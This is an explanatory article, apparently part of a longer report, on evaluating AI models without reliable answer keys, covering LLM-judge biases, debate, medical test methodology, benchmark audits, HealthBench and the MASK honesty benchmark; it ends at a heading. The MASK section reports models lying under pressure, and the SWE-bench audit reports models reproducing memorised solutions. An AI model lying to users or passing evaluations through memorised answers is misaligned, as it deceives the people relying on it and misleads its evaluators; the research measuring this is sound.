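Preferring the formatted answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since formatting could make it easier to read. But on 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted answer only 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The order of the answers hardly mattered, with scores of 0.04 or less.

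Judges may also favour answers from their own model family, which would distort a ranking that includes that family, but the evidence for this is less consistent. Soumik found that some judges preferred Gemini's answers and others preferred Claude's, and that judges didn't always prefer their own family's. Soumik also cites Yang and colleagues (2026), who found that self-preference isn't strongly related to how capable a judge is. If so, choosing a stronger judge won't reliably remove it.

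Better instructions help some judges. Soumik had judges score each answer on five criteria, reason step by step and compare every pair in both orders. This raised agreement with human verdicts by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's 71% agreement was the highest in the study.

Instructions to ignore citations can also make judges miss real differences in quality. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave judges pairs of answers with the same content, one of which also had source labels and other signs of evidence. GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Stricter instructions to ignore citations stopped worse answers from winning because of them, but the judges also began to call ties when one answer was better. In one set of 100 pairs, both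 answers reached the right conclusion, but the one with citations left out a step in the evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs, yet under stricter instructions the judges called some of these ties. Zhao and colleagues largely solved the problem by converting both answers into neutral summaries of their content and support, which the judge then compared. With this method, the judge chose the better answer in at least 96.5% of cases.

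### Separating quality from style

Evaluators can also try to remove style bias statistically by adding a bonus for length to the Bradley–Terry model, estimating it and subtracting it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons alone can't determine this bonus. Suppose a judge's verdicts make a long answer look 2 points stronger than a short one. The long answer could be 2 points better with no bonus, equally good with a bonus of 2, or 1 point worse with a bonus of 3. All three explanations predict the same verdicts. In tests on 48 sets of real verdicts, using up to 26 times as many comparisons added no information about the size of the bonus.

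The usual programs still produce a number, because they assume that quality is unrelated to length. Whether the correction helps depends on whether that assumption is true. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers in which quality was unrelated to length, and asked judges to find the five best. For five cheap judges, the correction raised the share of the best answers they found by 20 to 32 percentage points. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tended to be better, and the correction lowered the share found from 52% to 43%.

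The paper proposes two solutions. One is to write every answer in a short and a long version with the same content. Both versions are equal in quality, so the verdicts on these pairs measure the length bonus. The other is to collect a few trusted comparisons and apply the correction only if the corrected scores match them at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this test never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. The trials used only 60 separate sets of answers, so the true rate of harmful approvals could be as high as 6%. Even with 40 trusted comparisons, the test approved only 59% of the corrections that would have helped.

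The theorem still applies to either solution on its own. They address one known bias, but a judge that can't identify the right answer still can't after the bonus for length is removed. Evaluators need trusted labels to measure the remaining bias. A style correction can raise the limit only if it makes the judge's verdicts more accurate than the evaluated model's answers.

### Debate as help for a weaker judge

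Another way to make verdicts more accurate is to give the judge an argument to check. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and defend its answers. A second copy of the model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with each answer and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The researchers compared its verdicts with the known results and with the verdicts it gave when it was given only the defence.

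The gains in the table are in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Strong model → judge | Solves alone | Gain from critic | Judge checks: without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | 74% → 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | 63% → 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
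| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | 61% → 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | 68% → 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | 65% → 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized the arguments. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The critic's opening statement provided almost all the benefit, so further rounds of argument weren't worth running.

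Most of the improvement came from judges passing fewer wrong answers. The judge in the yes/no example was so misleading because it passed every wrong answer.

Debate can avoid the theorem's factor-of-two limit because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The strong models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but were right 76% to 91% of the time when they checked solutions. The successful judges, helped by the critic, came within three points of its macro-F1. Their verdicts were therefore probably more accurate than the answers they judged, and if so, the limit doesn't apply. Elasky and colleagues didn't measure how many trusted labels this would save.

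An evaluator could get about the same accuracy by using the critic's verdict directly. The main reason to keep a separate judge is that the critic may not be trustworthy, but no critic in these experiments was told to mislead the judge.

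## Imperfect gold standards: diagnostic tests and benchmark answer keys

Medical researchers faced the problem of an imperfect reference long before AI developers did. They often evaluate a new diagnostic test by comparing its results with those of an established test, called the gold standard if it is the best available. When the new test correctly detects an infection that the gold standard misses, the result is counted as a false positive. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) cites a 1971 example in which a computer program for diagnosing asthma and other lung diseases appeared to make more errors than it did because its evaluators took a physician's diagnosis as correct. In a later review, Walter and Irwig report that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests had no well-defined gold standard.

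### A new test that finds more infections

A test's sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are infected. The old test detects 70% of the infections and gives no false positives. The new test detects 95% and gives a false positive for 1% of uninfected patients. If the two tests miss infections independently, the average results are as follows.

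| | Old test positive | Old test negative |
|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 66.5 (all infected) | 37.5 (28.5 infected, 9 not) |
| New test negative | 3.5 (all infected) | 892.5 (1.5 infected, 891 not) |

Researchers who trust the old test will count 930 patients as uninfected. The new test clears 892.5 of them, so its specificity appears to be 892.5 / 930 = 96%, not its true 99%. They count 37.5 false alarms, but 28.5 of these are infections that only the new test detected. Even a perfect test would have an apparent specificity of only 900 / 930 = 97%. The new test's apparent sensitivity, 66.5 / 70 = 95%, is correct, but only because the old test gives no false alarms and the tests miss infections independently.

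If researchers know the old test's error rates, they can correct for them. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, lists seven methods for doing this. It adds that accurate error rates for the old test are often unavailable, in which case researchers can use additional tests.

### Retesting only the disagreements

The two tests disagree on 41 patients. In discrepant analysis, researchers give only these patients a third test and accept its result as the truth. This is cheap and corrects many of the old test's mistakes, but it favours the new test. The table shows the results with different third tests.

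| Third test | New test's apparent sensitivity | New test's apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| A perfect test | 96.4% | 99.0% |
| A coin toss | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| A test that always repeats the new test's result | 100% | 100% |
| *True values* | *95.0%* | *99.0%* |

A coin toss raises both figures even though it contains no information about who is infected. All 41 disagreements had already been counted against the new test, so retesting can only change results in its favour. Nobody retests the patients on whom the tests agree, including the 1.5 infected patients whom both tests missed, so even a perfect third test makes the new test look slightly too sensitive.

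The choice of third test matters most when it resembles the new one. Many of the new tests in the 1990s detected infections by copying a microbe's DNA, and a second test of the same type could repeat a false positive caused by a contaminated sample. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) studied a version of the method in which only patients who test positive on the new test and negative on the old one are tested further. *Discrepant Analysis* (McAdam, 2000) used a made-up example to show how much the method could inflate a test's apparent performance. *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method* (Hadgu, 2000) endorsed McAdam's conclusion that the method is inherently biased.

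Defenders of the method replied that its estimates of specificity were usually less biased than those from comparing the new test with the old one alone. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, disputed this, but in the example above the defenders are right if the third test is perfect. The estimated specificity rises from 96.0% to 99.0%, the correct value, though the estimated sensitivity is then off by 1.4 points. With a poor third test, researchers can't tell how much of the increase is a correction and how much is bias.

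In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, for example, retesting the samples on which the new test and the reference disagreed raised the new test's specificity from 88.6% to 93.6% and its sensitivity from 93.6% to 94.5%. Both figures would probably have risen whether or not the new test was right. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, lists this practice as an inappropriate way to report results, but it is still used. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test*, a more recent study in Chinese hospitals, reports 100% sensitivity for chlamydia in urine samples after DNA sequencing of only the samples on which two tests disagreed.

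The remedy is to retest a random sample of the cases where the tests agree, as well as those where they disagree. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* gives a way to calculate sensitivity and specificity from such a sample without assuming that the tests err independently. The sample may have to be large, because infections that both tests miss are rare. Retesting 10% of the patients with two negative results would have only about a one-in-seven chance of finding any of the 1.5 missed infections.

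### Composite standards and follow-up

Researchers can also combine several imperfect tests into a composite standard before they look at the new test's results. Suppose they add a second old test that also finds 70% of infections, independently of the first, and count a patient as infected if either test is positive. The composite finds 91 of the 100 infections, and the new test's apparent specificity rises to 98.1%.

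The composite also accumulates false alarms from both old tests. If each old test gives a false alarm for 1% of uninfected patients, the composite wrongly counts about 18 of those patients as infected. The new test is correctly negative for nearly all 18, but these results count as misses, so its apparent sensitivity falls from 95% to about 80%. Requiring both old tests to be positive would almost eliminate the false alarms, but it would miss about half of the infections. Including the new test in the composite is worse, because under the either-positive rule its false alarms would be counted as infections and never detected as errors.

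Another option is to wait and see which patients become ill. This provides evidence from outside the tests, but it takes time, and some infected people never develop symptoms. Doctors also treat patients who test positive, so a patient who stays healthy may have had a false positive or been treated successfully.

### Two tests and two populations

Hui and Walter found a way to estimate the error rates of both tests without knowing who is infected. Their method uses a latent class model, in which each patient's true state is an unknown that researchers infer from the pattern of results.

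Two tests have four possible combinations of results. The shares of patients with each combination add up to 100%, so measuring them in one population gives three independent equations. There are five unknowns: the infection rate θ, and each test's false-alarm rate α and miss rate β. The equation for patients who test positive on both is

**share positive on both = θ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ)α₁α₂.**

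The first term is for infected patients whom both tests detect, and the second is for uninfected patients whom both tests wrongly flag as infected. A second population adds three equations but only one unknown, its infection rate, which makes six equations and six unknowns. Three tests in a single population also work, with seven equations and seven unknowns.

The count is valid only under three assumptions. The infection rates must differ between the populations, since otherwise the second population adds no information. Each test must have the same error rates in both populations. The tests must also err independently given the patient's true state, so that their probabilities can be multiplied. The equations have a second solution, with infected and uninfected patients swapped, so researchers must also assume that at least one test is better than chance.

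Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 people in a sanatorium. The method estimated infection rates of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and miss rates of 3.4% for Mantoux and 3.1% for Tine. The estimated miss rates agree well with results from 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, in whom Mantoux had missed 3.0% of cases and Tine 3.3%. However, the errors of two skin tests are less obviously independent than those of an X-ray and a blood test, which is Hui and Walter's own example.

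When the independence assumption fails, the method can give wrong answers without any sign of error. Suppose that in the earlier example the old test also misses every infection the new test misses, and that a second population of 1,000 has 400 infections. The equations still have an exact solution, but it shows the new test finding 100% of infections instead of 95%, and the old test 74% instead of 70%. The estimated infection rates are 9.5% and 38% instead of the true 10% and 40%. Infected patients whom both tests miss look just like healthy patients, so the model counts them as healthy.

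Latent class models can allow for shared errors, but researchers have to decide how the errors are shared. Asselineau, Perez and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, studied tests for the bacterium *Campylobacter* and warned that different choices can give inconsistent estimates of accuracy. They added that researchers rarely check these choices thoroughly.

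### Do AI models make independent mistakes?

Without an answer key, AI developers could use the same approach to estimate how often a set of models are wrong, treating each model as a diagnostic test. But recent measurements show that language models' mistakes are far from independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice exam. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three wrong answers. Among 349 models on a separate leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they had different developers and designs.

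The overlap can be larger in newer tests. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, though some of those answers could have been lucky guesses.

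Researchers can express this overlap as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 when the judges err on exactly the same items, the number is

**n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).**

The table uses results from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*.

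| Study | Judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, each with 2 prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 leading models and 5 small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Kohli's nine judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% expected from independent judges with the same error rates. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

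The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' experiment come from different companies and were each 91% to 93% accurate, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker models to a panel made it equivalent to a larger number of independent judges, but did not always make its majority vote more accurate. The majority vote of the three leading models was right on 93.3% of the comparisons, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel.

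Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the reference. If an answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed the same 6 of 46 science questions. It lists faulty questions as a possible cause, along with shared training data and misconceptions. Kohli's reference was the majority opinion of 100 people on questions chosen partly because people disagreed about them.

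A few wrong reference labels could make accurate judges' errors look much more correlated than they are. Suppose judges choose the better of two answers and err independently 5% of the time, and 3% of the reference labels are wrong. Each judge will appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors will have a correlation of 0.33, more than half of the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured. For small models that are 66% accurate, the same wrong labels would produce a correlation below 0.02. The measured correlation for five such models was 0.20, so they clearly do share mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed their result, but they tried this only on the panel of small models. Repeating the test with the leading models on carefully checked labels would show how much of their correlation is real.

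### What shared mistakes do to the estimate

In a latent class model, two judges that make the same mistakes appear accurate. Suppose judges A and B always give the same verdict on yes/no questions and are each 80% accurate, while judge C is 90% accurate and errs independently of them. C agrees with the other two on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of questions. The model fits these results by estimating that A and B are always right and C is right 74% of the time, which ranks the most accurate judge last.

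Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's widely used latent class method from 1979 and a vote weighted by accuracy. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

The problem is worse when one model judges the same answer repeatedly. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models to judge 250 answers ten times each, using three prompts. On the easier of two sets of answers, ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A statistical model that assumed the verdicts were independent underestimated the judges' total error rate in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and answer set. Its 95% confidence intervals for how often a judge passes a wrong answer should have contained the true value in about 40 of the 42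 cases, but contained it in none.

Zhang and Martinez added one parameter to the model to describe how similar a judge's repeated verdicts are. The 95% intervals for both this error rate and the share of correct answers then contained the true value 90% of the time on the easier set. The added parameter raises the number of verdicts needed per answer from three to five. The model still requires a judge that passes right answers more often than wrong ones, and its results become unreliable if the difference is small.

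Prediction-powered inference avoids the independence assumption by using trusted labels, but those labels can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when a judge is calibrated on one annotator's labels, its error rates measure its agreement with that annotator. A correction exists, but it requires knowing the annotator's error rates and again assuming that errors are independent.

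### Wrong answers in the key

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 60. A perfect model scores 940. A model that repeats 40 of the key's mistakes and is otherwise right answers 960 questions correctly but scores 980. Each copied mistake raises the score by one point while reducing the number of correct answers by one.

A model can repeat the key's mistakes because it makes the same error as whoever wrote the key, for the same reason, or because the key was in its training data. Since 60 of this key's 1,000 answers are wrong, any score above 940 shows that a model has matched some of them. Mistakes in the key also matter more as models improve. A model that is 99% accurate answers only 20 more questions correctly than one that is 97% accurate, and the 60 mistakes can easily hide that difference.

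### Three audits in 2026

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model changes the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after software developers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three checking each. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark independently, mentions on its page *SWE-bench Verified* an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the problems had errors.

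OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 benchmark problems it reviewed. OpenAI selected these problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The tests for 49 of the 82 demanded details that the problem description didn't mention. In one case they required a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that used any other name failed. The tests for 26 others checked for extra features. One description asked for a single repair, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three separate faults.

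If all 82 problems were impossible, no model could legitimately score above 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned the later software version that introduced the required setting. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original solutions or exact problem details from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

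A few months later, OpenAI audited that benchmark too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

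A model that passes 80.3% of the tasks passes 587 of them. The engineers rejected all but 482 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass, which was the most common complaint about 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The faults therefore raised some scores and lowered others, and subtracting the broken tasks from the total wouldn't reveal a model's true score.

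The third audit covered FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains with support from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that in June Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. Most of the wrong answer keys had therefore lowered the models' scores without favouring any one model much.

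### Checking only the questions that models fail

The audit of SWE-bench Verified resembles discrepant analysis, because engineers reviewed only problems on which o3 and the tests often disagreed, not the other 362. The 82 faulty problems they found mean that at least 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty, while the 59.4% rate applies only to the problems that o3 found hard. Tests that are too lax would mostly be among the 362, since a model passes them easily. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro found many such tests, which suggests that some remain undetected in SWE-bench Verified.

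Correcting a key in this way also favours the model whose apparent failures determine which questions are checked. The model that scored 980 with the faulty key has only 20 apparent failures, and in all of them the model is right and the key is wrong. If auditors check those 20 and correct the key, the model scores 1,000, though it is still wrong on 40 questions. A perfect model now scores 960, because 40 wrong keys remain. The worse model still leads by 40 points, even though the audit has corrected a third of the key's mistakes.

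Selecting questions with several different models would help less than it seems, because leading models often make the same mistakes. AI-assisted reviews can cover every question cheaply, but an AI reviewer is also likely to overlook a wrong key if it would make the same mistake itself. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, people examined the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged but none of the other 445.

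As with medical tests, auditors can limit this bias by also checking a random sample of the questions that models pass. If engineers reviewed 60 of the 362 remaining SWE-bench Verified problems and found no faults, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 362 were faulty. With six engineers per problem, that would take 360 reviews, compared with at least 828 for the original audit.

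## Health advice and honesty measured without a reference answer

A chatbot can give many good answers to a worried parent, so no single text can be the reference answer. The simplest alternative is to have a judge rate each answer without a reference. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models rate the same answers ten times each. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Llama 70B, rating from 1 to 5, gave equal scores to about 43% of pairs in which GPT-4 had preferred one answer.

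Evaluators can work without a reference answer by asking a judge specific questions about each response. HealthBench does this for medical advice, using yes/no criteria written by physicians. MASK, a test of honesty, compares a model's statements under pressure with its statements without that pressure.

### Scoring an answer against physicians' criteria

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, it has 5,000 realistic health conversations in 49 languages, which OpenAI created with 262 physicians from 60 countries. The conversations have about 48,000 criteria between them. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, explains that each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and that a grader model decides separately whether an answer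 meets each one. The score for a conversation is

**points earned / total of all positive points.**

Suppose a parent writes that a three-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks whether it is safe to give paracetamol and wait until morning. A fever at this age needs urgent medical attention. The table shows a made-up rubric and three answers.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
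|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get urgent medical care | +10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that the fever could mean a serious infection | +5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Asks about feeding, breathing and alertness | +3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Says it is safe to wait until morning | −8 | Yes | No | No |
| **Score** | | 2/20 = 10% | 12/20 = 60% | 20/20 = 100% |

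Answer A contains more correct information than B but loses most of its points for dangerous advice. An answer that met only the last criterion would score −40%. The benchmark averages the scores of all conversations before limiting the result to between 0% and 100%, so dangerous answers can cancel out points earned in other conversations.

Like the MQM error scores used in translation, this measures absolute quality, so a model can score higher than a physician.

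### Scores at launch and since

At launch, OpenAI's o3 scored 60%, xAI's Grok 3 54%, Google's Gemini 2.5 52% and the older GPT-4o 32%. The grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another. That makes it about as good a grader as another physician, but physicians often disagree, and its errors, like any judge's, could still favour some models.

TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes an independent study in Nature Medicine that used 500 HealthBench items. GPT-5.2 scored 88, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 77, while two specialized clinical tools scored 62.6 and 61.3. The study may have selected and scored its items differently from OpenAI, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the launch figures. In the same study, 12 clinicians reviewed answers to 100 real clinical queries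 without knowing which system had written them. They also put the general models ahead of the clinical tools, which is good evidence that the rubric can detect a large difference in quality.

HealthBench no longer separates the newest models well. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026), a project that selects medical benchmarks, tested eight models on it, ranging from GPT-6 Astra to the much weaker Grok 4.3. The standard deviation of their scores was 4 points or less, the project's cut-off for dropping a benchmark. The project kept HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor with 525 cases based on clinicians' own use of chatbots.

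Average scores can also hide serious weaknesses. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that HealthBench scores fell by a third in a test of worst-case performance. On HealthBench Professional, the ten best models in the InclusionMed ranking scored between 21.0 and 62.5 on safety and ethics questions, a much wider range than their 47.6 to 64.6 on medical knowledge questions.

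### Physicians' own answers

OpenAI also had physicians answer HealthBench conversations themselves. Those who wrote without help scored lowest. Physicians who could see answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models improved on them, but physicians could no longer improve on answers from the April 2025 models, o3 and GPT-4.1. The models' answers matched or beat the physicians' in all five of the benchmark's categories, which include accuracy and communication.

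The HealthBench Professional comparison gave physicians better conditions. Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark at OpenAI, matched each case with a specialist, who had unlimited time and internet access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the physicians scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 48.1 and a version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinical work 59.0. About a third of the cases came from physicians deliberately looking for weaknesses in models, which probably made the test harder for models than for people.

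Answers can therefore be better than the ones experts write. If evaluators had used the physicians' answers as the reference, a model that copied them exactly would have received full marks for answers that scored only 43.7 against physicians' own criteria. Experts can describe a better answer than they usually write because checking is easier than writing, and because several physicians reviewed each rubric. But the criteria are also incomplete, since an answer gets no credit for a correct and useful point that none of the physicians thought to list.

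The test measures written advice, so these results also don't show that the models are better doctors. OpenAI pointed out that physicians don't normally answer patients in long chat messages, and a physician who could examine the baby would have information that no chatbot has.

The rubric could also explain the physicians' low scores, but another comparison suggests that it isn't the whole explanation. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a separate panel of physicians directly compared 3,500 answers. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant above physicians who had unlimited time and internet access, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI ran this test itself and has not published the results for outside review.

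Experts did far better than models in a test of business advice. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts wrote 413 questions about decisions facing European companies, each with a checklist of points a good answer should cover. The experts also answered 33 of the questions, and two other experts graded each answer without knowing who wrote it. They passed 92.4% of the experts' answers, while the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, gave passing answers to 56.9% of the full set of questions.

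Much of this gap could come from the design. The experts who wrote the answers also wrote the checklists, so they knew which points would count. They also rewrote each question or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until Claude Haiku 4.5 covered at most 60% of the points. But graders ranked the expert's answer above every model's 74% of the time, which suggests that the experts' lead was at least partly real. A fairer test would use experts who had not seen the checklists and questions not filtered against a model.

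### Long answers

A rubric with mostly positive criteria rewards answers that cover a lot, because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion and loses points only if it meets a negative one. In the example above, answer C scores 40 points more than B, but B's one clear instruction might help a frightened parent more. A physician who leaves out background information because the patient doesn't need it can lose points for a sensible decision. A higher score alone therefore doesn't show that a model's answer would be more useful to the patient.

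HealthBench Professional subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000 to correct for this, so an answer of 4,000 characters loses about 6 points. The choice of penalty may affect which model looks best. In the InclusionMed tests, Claude Opus 5.5 met 84% of the completeness criteria, compared with 74% for GPT-6 Astra, and 77% of the medical accuracy criteria, compared with 76%. After the length adjustment, however, Astra scored higher in all six areas of medical expertise, including clinical decision-making (63.6 against 59.5). Astra also did better on some other criteria, such as communication, so length probably explains only part of its lead.

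Choosing the size of the penalty means judging how much a reader's time is worth. To find out whether the extra length helps, evaluators would have to measure something else, such as how well patients understand an answer and whether they act on it correctly.

### Testing honesty against a model's own belief

Many tests of honesty measure accuracy, because they compare a model's statements with the facts. A model with more knowledge will look more honest on such a test, even if it lies whenever lying is useful. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy by defining a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and is meant to be accepted as true by someone else.

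Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a fact that can be checked, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has four steps:

1. The model receives a realistic request that gives it a reason to lie. For example, a client might want a press statement claiming that poverty has almost disappeared.
2. In separate conversations, researchers ask the model about the same fact three times in a neutral way. If the fact is a yes/no matter, they also ask two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief.
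3. Another language model works out which position each response takes, or records that it takes none.
4. A program compares the statement from step 1 with the belief from step 2 to measure honesty. It compares the belief with the facts to measure accuracy.

The table shows the possible results when the model has a belief and makes a clear statement.

| Model's belief | Statement under pressure | Accurate belief? | Honest statement? |
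|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Below 5% | Yes | No |
| Below 5% | Below 5% | No | Yes |
| Below 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

In the last row, the model's statement is true but still counts as a lie, because the model believed the opposite. The test uses the model's own neutral answer as the reference instead of the correct answer, so a model can be fully honest on this test while being wrong about everything.

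In some examples, the experimenters set the facts themselves. They give the model private information, such as a fault in a product, and a role that encourages it to mislead the user. Because they set the facts and told them to the model, they don't need to ask what it believes, and they avoid the problem of a wrong answer key.

### What MASK found

Ren and colleagues tested about 30 models available in early 2025. The last column below is calculated from their results and leaves out cases in which the model avoided the question or had no consistent belief.

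| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Accurate belief | Lies as share of clear statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | 27% | 26% | 82% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 45% | 34% | 79% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22% | 28% | 50% | 72% | 56% |
| Grok 2 | 14% | 63% | 23% | 73% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14% | 13% | 73% | 23% | 49% |

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to have lower honesty scores (−0.60). The lower honesty scores are partly due to how the benchmark calculates its main score, which is 100% minus the share of lies. Llama 3.2 1B has the best score in the table, 87%, although nearly half of its clear statements were lies. It scores well because it has few beliefs about the answers for its statements to contradict.

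When Ren and colleagues excluded cases in which a model had no belief, the negative correlation between model size and honesty became weaker. They also repeated each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. By this count, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 42% of the examples, compared with 27% in a single attempt. With both changes, the correlation disappeared. The data therefore support their claim that larger models are not more honest, but are only weak evidence that larger models are less honest.

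Instructing models to be honest reduced the problem but didn't remove it. One such instruction raised Llama 2 7B's honesty score by 12 points. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether it had told the truth. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict 84% of the time, which suggests that most of these cases weren't simple mistakes.

### Limits of the honesty test

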